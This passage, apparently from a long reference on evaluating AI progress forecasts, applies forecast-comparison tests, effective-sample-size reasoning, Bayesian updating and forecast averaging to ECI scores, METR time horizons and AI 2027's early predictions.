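Someone who wanted a significant result could start in June 2025 and report p = 0.04. Diebold warns that tests on held-out data give analysts another way to make this kind of selection, because they can try several split dates. The Coroneo-Iacone test gives nearly the same result from all three origins. The extra outcomes from the earlier origins have longer lead times and more strongly correlated errors, so they add less evidence than one would expect from their number.

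Filling in a value for every day would distort the test far more. The four releases span 125 days. If the daily differentials had the same mean and standard deviation as the four in the table, an ordinary t-test would give a statistic of 11.

### Counting wins and resampling

The sign test counts how often each method was closer and ignores the size of the differentials. If the differentials are independent and each method is equally likely to win, the number of wins for one method follows the same distribution as the number of heads in T fair coin tosses. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, point out that the test is exact in small samples and doesn't need normal errors or a constant variance.

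The line won on all four outcomes. If each method had an even chance of winning each outcome, the probability that one of them would win all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is the smallest two-sided p-value that four outcomes can give, so the test could not have been significant at the 5% level, whatever happened between February and June 2026. Significance would require at least six outcomes, all won by the same method (p = 0.03).

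The sign test also loses information by ignoring the size of the misses. Of the two lines from GPT-5 that opened this reference, the faster one was closer for only four of seven models, so the sign test gives p = 1. But the slower line's misses were much larger at the end, and the t-test, which takes size into account, gives p = 0.17. That difference in size would matter to a company that can absorb small errors but not large ones.

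The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differentials by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. It uses more information than the sign test, but it assumes that the differentials are symmetric around their median. With four wins out of four, it also gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125.

Diebold and Lopez describe handling correlated outcomes by splitting the series into k series, each containing outcomes far enough apart to be independent, and testing each series at 1/k of the usual significance level. If only neighbouring differentials are correlated, the ECI example splits into two series of two outcomes, and the smallest possible p-value in each is 0.5.

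The paired bootstrap resamples the loss differentials, using the kind of resampling METR uses for time horizons. The middle 95% of the resampled means forms an interval. Resampling the differentials keeps both methods' errors on the same model together, so an outcome that was hard for both to forecast doesn't count against only one of them.

With four differentials, there are only 4⁴ = 256 possible draws, so all of them can be listed. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 14.5 squared points. It excludes zero because every observed differential is positive and resampling cannot produce a negative one, so the interval does not by itself show a significant win for the line. The t-test's interval, from −4.5 to 20.5, is more believable because it allows for outcomes unlike those already seen. When outcomes are correlated, analysts resample blocks of neighbouring differentials, which requires a record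 long enough to contain many blocks.

### When one curve contains the other

Among Epoch AI's eight curves, the quadratic becomes the straight line when c, its coefficient on t², is zero, so the two models are nested. This biases the comparison against the quadratic. If progress is really linear, the best value of c is zero, but fitting the quadratic to noisy data will give some other value, which adds an error to its forecasts that the straight line avoids. The usual test takes equal accuracy as its starting assumption, so it is centred on the wrong value, because the quadratic should look slightly worse even if its only fault is one unnecessary term.

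Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this by subtracting the squared distance between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error. For each outcome, they calculate

(y − f₁)² − [(y − f₂)² − (f₁ − f₂)²],

where f₁ is the smaller model's forecast and f₂ the larger one's. They then test whether the average is above zero, with a one-sided critical value of 1.645 at the 5% level. In 48 sets of simulations where the smaller model was true, the median false alarm rate of a 10% test was about 8% with the adjustment. Without it, the rate was below 1%, so the ordinary test would also have missed many real improvements.

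For example, the single line and the quadratic refitted in the section on backtests forecast 158.5 and 162.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro. For Claude Fable 5, they forecast 160.2 and 165.3.

| Model | Squared error, line | Squared error, quadratic | Difference | Adjustment | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 10.2 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 25.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.3 | 7.8 | −2.6 | 26.0 | 23.5 |

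The Clark-West adjusted difference for Claude Fable 5 is large and positive even though the quadratic missed by more than the line. It equals 2(y − f₁)(f₂ − f₁), so it is positive whenever the larger model moves the forecast in the right direction, however far it overshoots. A positive result is therefore evidence that progress curves upward, but it doesn't show that the fitted quadratic is the better forecast to use.

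The two adjusted values happen to be close together, which gives a t-statistic of 23 and a one-sided p-value of 0.01. This does not prove acceleration, because both values come from the same two fits, and an estimate of spread from two correlated numbers is almost worthless.

Diebold would also question the exercise, because he argues that his test was meant for comparing forecasts and that many economists misuse it to compare models. For finding out whether the trend bends, methods that use all the data are more powerful than methods that set some aside for testing, and he recommends criteria such as AIC and BIC. He denies that testing on held-out data is the best protection against overfitting, but still considers it useful for learning when and why one method did better. That may be the main use of held-out data for AI trends, because forecasters mostly want to know how each method performed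 when reasoning models arrived.

### When the better method depends on the circumstances

Two methods can be equally accurate on average while each is better under recognisable conditions. For example, a straight line might be more accurate when new models are only larger versions of old ones, and a more flexible curve after developers introduce a new training method. Diebold notes that analysts can test for this by regressing the loss differential on other variables, and he credits Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White with an important development of the idea in 2006.

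The Giacomini-White test uses only variables known when the forecasts were made. Let xₜ be a list of q such variables, usually including the constant 1 and perhaps the previous differential. The analyst multiplies each by the next differential, zₜ₊₁ = xₜdₜ₊₁, and averages the products. If neither method is predictably better, every average should be close to zero. The statistic

T z̄′Ω̂⁻¹z̄

combines them, where Ω̂ is the estimated covariance matrix of the products. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. With the constant as the only variable, the test is equivalent to a Diebold-Mariano test. A significant result with more variables can suggest a rule for switching methods, such as using the flexible curve after the line has had a large miss.

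The test also treats the estimation procedure as part of the method. A simple line may beat a correct but complicated model that needs more data than anyone has, and Giacomini and White count this as a real advantage. Their theory requires the amount of data used in each fit to stay limited, so that estimation errors never disappear. A line through the last five record-setting models meets that condition, but Epoch AI's backtests don't, because the data used for fitting keep growing.

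Four differentials are far too few to estimate two averages, their variances and their covariance. The conditions of interest are also rare. The ECI has had one obvious change of regime since 2023, so a test of whether flexible curves do better after such changes would have only one example.

### Corrections for many methods

So far each test has compared two methods chosen in advance. But Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared eight curves on four measures, with four ways of preparing the data. Comparing the single line with each of the other seven curves makes 112 comparisons, before counting the different evaluation windows.

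With enough methods in the comparison, one will beat the baseline by luck. If seven curves are each as accurate as the single line, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one curve beats the line on all four outcomes is 1 − (15/16)⁷ = 36%. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With seven comparisons, each needs p < 0.007, which on 3 degrees of freedom means a t-statistic of about 6.6, instead of the 3.2 needed for a single comparison at the 0.05 level.

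The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the methods are similar. An exponential and a quadratic fitted to the same points will usually both win or both lose, so testing them gives fewer chances of a lucky win than testing two unrelated methods.

White's reality check, from 2000, takes account of this. It tests whether the best of k methods really beats a baseline. For each method, the analyst averages the baseline's loss minus the method's loss, d̄ₖ, and takes the largest result:

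V = max over k of √T d̄ₖ.

The analyst then estimates how large V would be by luck alone. This involves resampling the outcomes many times, with the same draws for all methods to preserve the similarities between them, and calculating the maximum of √T(d̄ₖ* − d̄ₖ) each time, where d̄ₖ* is the average in the resampled data. Subtracting the original average, d̄ₖ, imposes the assumption that no method has an advantage. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this maximum is at least as large as V.

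The list of methods in the reality check has to include every method the analyst tried, even those left out of the final publication. But adding very poor methods can raise the p-value and hide a good one. The reality check also relies on the bootstrap, which works poorly with small samples, so a handful of AI releases won't give a trustworthy distribution for the maximum.

When a comparison has no natural baseline, an analyst can use the model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason published in 2011. The analyst starts with all the methods and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the worst method and tests the rest, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. In large samples, the methods that remain include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

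The set is small when the data are informative and large when they aren't. With a year of ECI records, it would probably include most of the curves. That would accurately reflect the evidence, but readers could mistake it for an endorsement of each curve. Epoch AI's leave-one-out stability rule also produces a set of good curves, but the probability that this set contains the best one is unknown.

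### Scores that nobody had in December 2025

The ECI example has another defect, which no change of test can fix. The line uses only models released by 11 December 2025, but their scores come from the 1 September 2026 edition.

Because Epoch AI refits the whole index each time, the results of GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 may have influenced the scores used to fit the line. The comparison also takes the competing method's pace of 6 points a year from the September analysis.

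Economists have the same problem with figures such as national output, which statistical agencies revise for years. Diebold says that a fair reconstruction needs the data as they stood on each date, and that researchers rarely use them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer contain the original figures, and a trading strategy backtested on the revised ones would react to losses that investors couldn't see at the time.

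Paleka and colleagues call forward forecasts the gold standard. In the ECI example, an analyst who had saved the December 2025 edition could refit the line to it and check whether the result changes. The revisions may be too small to matter here, since the line won the last two comparisons by 1.7 and 2.7 points, but confirming this requires the old edition.

The current scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, 156.1 to 161.2, contains both forecasts, as does its interval for GPT-5.3 Codex. For GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the line's forecast is inside the interval and the rival's is below it. The evidence against the rival therefore comes mostly from two models released seven weeks apart.

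### What to report when the test is not significant

The p-value of 0.14 for these four outcomes is too high to rule out luck at the usual 5% threshold. That doesn't mean the two methods are equally good, or that there is a 14% chance that they are. Someone who had to choose one of the two lines in June 2026 should still have chosen the steeper one, which was closer every time. A forecaster has to use some method, and the 5% threshold isn't based on the consequences of choosing badly.

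Exact equality was never very plausible either. Two lines that rise at 13 and 6 points a year will almost certainly differ in accuracy, and with enough data a test would detect it. The useful question is how large the difference is. (The number of outcomes this would take is a matter for *How much a short window can show*.)

Absolute errors make the size easier to understand than squared ones. The line missed by 1.5 points on average and the rival by 2.8. The difference is 1.35 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.1. At the fitted pace of 13.1 points a year, the line was ahead by about five weeks of AI progress, and the interval runs from ten days in the rival's favour to twelve weeks in the line's. (The p-value for absolute errors is 0.09. An analyst who tries both kinds of error and reports the lower p-value is making another undeclared comparison.)

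That interval is too narrow because it still assumes independent outcomes. Using the Coroneo-Iacone method to allow for correlation would widen it considerably but leave the estimate at 1.35 points. The estimate and interval together show whether a difference is small and precisely measured or large and poorly measured, while "not significant" could describe either. Nguyen and Fithian also gave intervals for the differences in their held-out comparison of time horizon methods.

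An analyst can also compute posterior odds, by starting with odds between the two forecasts and multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the outcomes. If both forecasts had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the four ECI outcomes would favour the line by 53 to 1. With a standard deviation of 3 points, they would favour it by 6 to 1. Neither forecaster stated an uncertainty, so the analyst has to choose one after the fact, and choosing 3 points instead of 2 cuts the odds about ninefold. Forecasters who publish full distributions avoid this problem, because the analyst can use their stated probabilities.

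## How much a short window can show

The four outcomes in the last comparison were too few to rule out luck. More outcomes would help, but less than if they were independent, because the same events affect many of them. Figures below without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

### How many outcomes a year holds

Seven models set ECI records in the year after GPT-5 came out, but these may not be seven independent tests of a forecast, because one advance can raise many results at once. When reasoning models arrived, they lifted three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report. Anyone who had predicted that reasoning models would speed up progress would have been right three times for the same reason. Around the same time, developers also began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so we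 can't tell from the record which change mattered most.

Suppose n outcomes have scores with the same variance σ², and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For independent outcomes it would be σ² divided by their number, so the effective sample size is

n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Ten outcomes with a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5 provide as much information as 10/5.5 = 1.8 independent ones. A hundred provide as much as 1.98, and adding more can never raise this above 1/ρ, which is 2. With a correlation of 0.1, ten outcomes provide as much information as 5.3 independent ones.

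A correlation of 0.5 would mean that half the variance in each score comes from something all the outcomes share, such as a new training method. The true figure for AI is unknown. A year contains perhaps one or two such events, far too few to estimate how much they matter. When two methods are compared, the relevant correlation is between loss differentials, which may be lower because some shared surprises cancel out.

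Scores on different benchmarks aren't perfectly correlated either. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores a record 170 on a version of the index for mathematics, but its 164 on the software engineering version is below Fable 5.1's 167. Forecasts of both subjects therefore provide more evidence than a forecast of one, but probably less than two unrelated forecasts.

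When evaluation windows overlap, the number of scored forecasts also overstates the amount of evidence. Suppose an analyst makes a six-month forecast at the start of each month from January to July and has scored all seven by the end of the year. The January and February forecasts share five of their six months. If each month brings an independent surprise, the average of the seven errors is only as informative as the average of 1.6 independent ones. Two forecasts covering separate halves of the year would be more informative because they would weight every month equally, whereas June and July each fall in six of the seven windows and January and December each fall in one.

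Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can exploit questions that share a cause. Many questions about American politics in 2025, for example, depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. Suppose ten questions will all resolve Yes if an event with a 50% chance happens, and No if it doesn't. An honest forecaster answers 50% on each and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who answers 90% on each gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The gambler's expected score is worse, at 0.41, but he still beats the honest forecaster half the time.

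Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each. A forecaster who gambles on one 50-50 event in each of three periods would have to guess all three correctly to win, which has a 12.5% chance. A ranking from a single year of AI progress can't separate forecasters who gamble from those who don't in this way.

### The wait before two growth rates can be told apart

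In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the doubling time of the time horizon at about seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have been faster since 2024. METR's later estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days, or a little over four months. If two forecasts start from the same horizon and one doubles every 4 months while the other doubles every 7, they move apart by

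1/4 − 1/7 = 0.107 doublings a month.

The standard error of one measured horizon is about 0.54 doublings, judging by METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 (see *Errors and revisions in the observed values*). The forecasts diverge by 0.107 doublings a month, so the gap between them reaches 1.96 standard errors, or 1.06 doublings, after 9.9 months. Doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months are much harder to separate, because they diverge by only 0.028 doublings a month and take 38 months to reach the same gap.

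If two forecasts differ by about two standard errors of the measurement and one of them is right, a single measurement has only an even chance of differing significantly from the other forecast at the 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors.

| What the analyst has | Months to separate 4 from 7 | Months to separate 4 from 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement at the end | 10 | 38 |
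| One measurement, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 14 | 54 |
| A new model every two months | 8 | 20 |
| One measurement, plus release-to-release scatter of 0.5 doublings | 13 | 52 |
| A new model every two months, plus the same scatter | 10 | 26 |

More models shorten the wait because each adds information about the slope. If the analyst fits a line from a known starting point to models released t₁, t₂ and so on months later, the standard error of the growth rate is

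σ/√(t₁² + t₂² + …),

where σ is the standard error of one measurement. Later models count for more, since the forecasts have had longer to diverge.

Scatter around the trend lengthens the period needed to test a forecast. One developer may release a model built mainly for software work and another a cheaper general model, so their horizons would fall above and below the trend even with perfect measurement. Adding the variances of the scatter and the measurement error gives a standard deviation of √(0.54² + 0.5²) = 0.74 doublings.

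These waits are calculated as if the starting horizon were known exactly. If it has its own independent error of 0.54 doublings, the waits for one measurement rise from 10 and 38 months to 14 and 54. But METR tests successive models on mostly the same tasks, so much of their error is probably shared. The version 1.1 horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have a scatter of only 0.3 doublings around a straight line fitted to their logarithms. Shared errors don't change the growth rate, so if the error they don't share is 0.3 doublings, one measurement can separate the first pair of rates in under six months and the second in 21.

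Errors that affect only the newest models matter more, because they look like a change in the growth rate. METR (2026) recalculated its horizons without the publicly available tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This drop is 0.74 doublings, about as much as forecasts with 4-month and 7-month doubling times diverge in seven months. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

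Large differences take much less time to detect. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes, 1.8 doublings lower, with an upper bound of 281 minutes. Eight months were enough to count against such fast progress, though the revised interval for GPT-5 extends to exactly 8 hours.

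Greenblatt also gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. Telling those rates apart with a single measurement at the end of the period would take about 17 months. With less than eight months of data from 2025, he could judge whether progress had been explosive much better than whether it had sped up.

### When one new result changes the verdict

In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex from their published benchmark results. He put ten benchmarks on a common scale, much as the ECI does, and used eight models that METR had already measured to fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. His method rated Opus 4.6 far above Codex, largely because Opus 4.6 scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

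Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many of the same benchmarks. Gemini also did very well on ARC-AGI-2, so refitting the scale lowered that benchmark's estimated difficulty and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro, a software test. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had any new results. They had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%, so the rest of the comparison depended on the estimated difficulty of the other benchmarks, which Gemini's results alone had changed.

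Ajeya Cotra revised her forecast within weeks of making it. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She explains in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she started from the 5-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, extended the 2019 to 2025 trend to get somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra's new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

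That is a very large revision. If her January forecast was roughly normal in doublings, its standard deviation was 0.84, and it implied less than a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate can't justify so large a change by itself. On the way from 5 hours to 24, a steady trend would have passed 6.7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, so the surprise was 0.83 doublings. Cotra quotes an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, which implies a standard error of 0.93 doublings. When both the forecast and the measurement have normal errors, the best estimate moves by

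surprise × (forecast variance)/(forecast variance + measurement variance).

If the surprise was a one-off jump, and all the uncertainty in her January forecast was about such jumps, her median rises by 0.83 × 0.71/(0.71 + 0.86) = 0.38 doublings, from 24 hours to 31. If all her uncertainty was about the growth rate instead, the median rises only to 26 hours, because two and a half months of progress give little information about a rate.

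Cotra had other evidence, and she says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and it solved four of those reliably. AI agents had also built imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. These examples may well deserve more weight than the horizon estimate, but how much more is a matter of judgement.

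The next measurement didn't settle which of her forecasts was better. In May, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is inside her January range but also compatible with more than 100 hours. She doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year, and made her new guess conditional on someone being able to measure it. Her revised forecast is therefore much harder to score than the original.

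Including a single model can also change whether a trend is statistically significant. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, newer models' success rates seemed to fall less steeply as tasks got longer, but the trend across companies became significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added to the data.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and the rate had not changed. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. A one-off jump and a faster rate fit the public record about equally well but imply very different forecasts for the following year.

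### The sigmoid and the exponential

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data in February 2026 shows how much a forecast can depend on its formula. Their basic model is

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the S-shaped function from the first section and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the speed and the date of the rise. METR's exponential, h = exp(β₀ + β₁d), has no ceiling.

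Early on, the two are almost identical. The S-curve's growth rate at any moment is

δ₁(1 − h/γ),

so while the horizon is a small fraction of the ceiling, it grows almost exponentially. Suppose the ceiling is 100 hours and the horizon at first doubles every 4 months. When it reaches 12 hours, growth will have slowed only to a doubling every 4.5 months, and that is the difference that one measurement would take about three years to detect. The slowdown would become obvious sooner than that, because it gets stronger as the horizon approaches the ceiling. But data from the early part of the curve say almost nothing about whether the ceiling is 100 hours or 1,000.

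Ge and colleagues nevertheless got an exact date for the inflection point. Because they fitted the horizon itself instead of its logarithm, the early models, with horizons of seconds or minutes, had hardly any influence on the fit. Only five of their 15 models came out in 2025, and those five in effect determined three parameters.

Ge and colleagues' in-sample errors are also weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Their more elaborate model separates basic ability from reasoning, and they tried three shapes for each part. The version with S-curves had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for the version with exponentials, and they take this as support for S-shaped growth. But with its reasoning factor set close to one, the exponential version can reproduce METR's simple curve almost exactly, and that curve's error is 340. The exponential version did worse because they fitted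 it to results on individual tasks but scored it on horizons.

The simple S-curve implied a ceiling of at most 7 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already made that look unlikely, and even on private tasks alone, METR's figure for the model is slightly above 7 hours. METR later reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The two models were tested on many of the same tasks, so their results aren't independent, but together they make this curve very hard to defend.

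The elaborate model is harder to test because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then level off. Ge and colleagues put the inflection for basic ability in November 2024, about a year and a half before the one for reasoning. They also prove that, in a simplified version with evenly spaced inflection points, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling by the last inflection point, which leaves at most two more doublings unless there is a new breakthrough.

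Results from before July 2026 can therefore show that both of those forecasts were too low, but not which was better. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes gives about 9 hours on 8 May 2026, when METR reported at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Doubling every four months gives 17 hours. The strongest alternative to an early plateau is therefore a faster exponential than the one Ge and colleagues used.

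Later evidence doesn't look like a plateau. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 was also 3.5 points above the record that stood through the summer. Neither result tests for a plateau directly, because the November update uses a different set of tasks and the ECI measures something else.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper by Ge and colleagues first in a list of premature forecasts that growth would level off, ahead of repeated official forecasts for solar power and birth rates. Its main evidence is that the next model was far above the fitted S-curve. This is a fair criticism of the curve, but Ge and colleagues had said they were only showing how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, not offering a rigorous forecast. A later version for the machine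 learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and is easier to judge by its prediction.

Astral Codex Ten accepts that every exponential eventually ends and proposes a rule for people who don't understand what drives it. Such a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

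t/(T + t).

Counting from 2019 gives T = 7 years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. But according to the essay, T should be measured from the last time the trend changed. If reasoning models changed it in September 2024, T was only about a year and a half in early 2026, and the chance was 57%. The rule gives a useful default, but its estimate depends on what counts as a change in the trend, which is often unclear from a short record.

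### How far one result should move an opinion

The posterior odds in the previous section follow Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(outcome | method A)/P(outcome | method B).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. If both methods gave the outcome the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however dramatic the outcome was.

Take the forecasts that the horizon doubles every 4 or every 7 months, both starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes. Six months later, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, they predicted 10.1 and 6.5 hours. The measured 12 hours is 0.25 doublings above the faster forecast and 0.89 above the slower one. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, the likelihood ratio is

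exp[(0.89² − 0.25²)/(2 × 0.93²)] = 1.5.

Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the faster one a 60% chance, up from 50%, though many people took the result as a sign of sudden acceleration. If the measurement had been as precise as the one for Opus 4.5, the likelihood ratio would have been 3.5 and the new probability 78%.

The result for Claude Mythos Preview adds more, even though it is only a lower bound. If its error is as large as that for Opus 4.6, the probability of a horizon of at least 16 hours was 54% under the faster forecast and 17% under the slower one, a ratio of 3.1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4.8, or a probability of 83% for the faster rate.

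That multiplication assumes independent errors. A simple correction for correlated errors is to raise the combined ratio to the power n_eff/n, where n is the number of outcomes and n_eff is the effective number of independent outcomes. With two outcomes and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is 1.33 and the power is two thirds, so the ratio falls from 4.8 to 2.8 and the probability to 74%. The correction is exact for equally correlated normal errors when the two forecasts differ by the same amount on every outcome, and approximate otherwise. In the previous section, the odds in favour of the fitted line from the four ECI outcomes were 53 to 1 assuming independent errors, but they fall to about 5 to 1 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

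Starting odds still matter after so little evidence. Someone who had favoured the seven-month rate by 10 to 1, because it had described the trend since 2019, would still favour it by about 3.5 to 1 after both results. Someone who had started at even odds would now favour the other rate. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence. The odds compare only these two rates, and the true one could be something else, so a high probability for one of them doesn't make it a good forecast.

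### Weighting several methods

An analyst who can't tell which method is best can average them. In many fields, a plain average predicts at least as well as one that gives more weight to methods with smaller past errors. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. It arises partly because the weights are estimated from the past record and have errors of their own.

Suppose method 1's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and method 2's have 1.25, and the errors are independent. The best weight for method 1 is

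w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²) = 0.61.

The table shows the expected squared error when the analyst knows this weight, ignores it, or estimates it from four past outcomes.

| Weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Method 1 alone | 1.00 |
| Best possible weights | 0.61 |
| Equal weights | 0.64 |
| Weights estimated from four outcomes | 0.73 |
| Halfway between equal and estimated weights | 0.65 |

Equal weights are almost as accurate as the best weights, because moderately wrong weights hardly increase the error. Weights estimated from four outcomes can be very wrong, since Method 2 will sometimes do well by chance and get most of the weight. In this example, estimated weights need nearly 20 independent outcomes to do as well as equal ones, which is more than two and a half years of ECI records. It would take longer if the outcomes were correlated.

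Equal weighting loses its advantage when one method is clearly worse. If method 2's errors had a standard deviation of 2, equal weights would give an expected squared error of 1.25, worse than method 1 alone, while weights estimated from four outcomes would give 0.97. Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable default for methods that have passed some basic check, but not for every published forecast.

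Critics of equal weighting object that it gives near-duplicate forecasts too much influence. For GPT-5.5 Pro, the single line, the reasoning split and the quadratic refitted earlier predicted 158.5, 159.4 and 162.5 ECI points, an average of 160.1. Adding two more upward-bending curves that also predict 162.5 would raise the average to 161.1 without adding any new information about AI. The new average happens to be closer to the actual score of 161.7, but for Claude Fable 5 the same duplication would increase the error from 0.3 points to 0.9.

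The usual way to keep similar methods from dominating an average is to group them, average within each group, and average the results. Treating the two straight-line methods as one group and the upward-bending curves as another gives 160.7 points for GPT-5.5 Pro, however many copies of the quadratic someone adds. If three methods are identical, a fourth is independent and all are equally accurate, a simple average of the four has 0.63 times the expected squared error of a single method, and grouping reduces this to 0.50 times.

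Estimating weights from past errors is a poor way to deal with duplicates. If the errors of the two methods in the table had a correlation of 0.95, the best weights would be 2 and −1, but at 0.90 they would be 1.4 and −0.4. A handful of outcomes is too few to distinguish those correlations, but an analyst can see without any outcomes that two methods use the same data and nearly the same formula. Grouping the methods still involves judgement. The reasoning split, for example, could belong with the straight lines because of its formula, or by itself because it leaves out older models when forecasting new ones. If analysts choose the groups before the results arrive, they at least can't choose them to favour the winner.

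## Judging long-range forecasts by their first years

Nobody can score the main claims of long-range AI forecasts yet, but analysts can check a scenario's predictions for its first year, the growth rates a model assumed, or the forecasters' record on questions that resolved sooner. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### The pace of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes many dated numbers, and the group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 of them with what happened. It expresses each result as a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as in the scenario.

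One formula that fits this definition uses time. If the scenario needs s months to reach today's real value, and t months have passed, then

pace = s/t.

For a quantity that the scenario raises in a straight line, this equals the share of the predicted rise that happened on time:

pace = (observed − start)/(predicted − start).

On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario started from 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so the pace was

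(74.5 − 72)/(85 − 72) = 2.5/13 = 0.19.

A pace calculated over such a short period depends heavily on the starting value, the scale and the date assigned to "mid-2025". Starting from 70%, the best score that AI Digest's organisers accepted in May 2025, would raise the pace to 4.5/15 = 0.30. Using log-odds with the original start would give 0.16. By the end of 2025, nine months after the April start, the best score was 80.9%. The scenario's line reaches that score in about two months if "mid-2025" means 1 July, which gives a pace of 0.23. If it means the end of August, the pace is 0.38. All of these values are well below 1, but they differ by a factor of more than two.

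The time horizon result was either much better or mediocre, depending on which AI 2027 curve the grader uses. METR's 80% horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the project's original chart, which contained an error. Both curves lead to a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Dividing the 23 months from April 2025 by these two paces moves that date to February 2027 or February 2028, respectively.

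### Averaging the predictions

The project summarises the 2025 results as a pace of roughly 65%. It averages within categories such as compute and revenue, then across them, which gives 58% to 66% depending on whether it uses means or medians. Without this grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The direct average is higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and most of these were close to schedule. If the seven had an average pace of 1, the other eight would average only 0.53. The project prefers the category average because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not about how much there will be. That is a good reason, but the project gave it in the same post as the results, so readers can't tell whether it would have chosen the same average if that average had favoured the scenario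 less or more.

To turn a pace into a date, divide the scenario's remaining time by it:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025)/pace.

AI 2027 shows the takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, over the course of 2027. At a pace of 65%, the formula gives late 2027 to mid-2029, the same dates as the project's. The other averages give these:

| Average | Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
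|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Categories, highest | 66% | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

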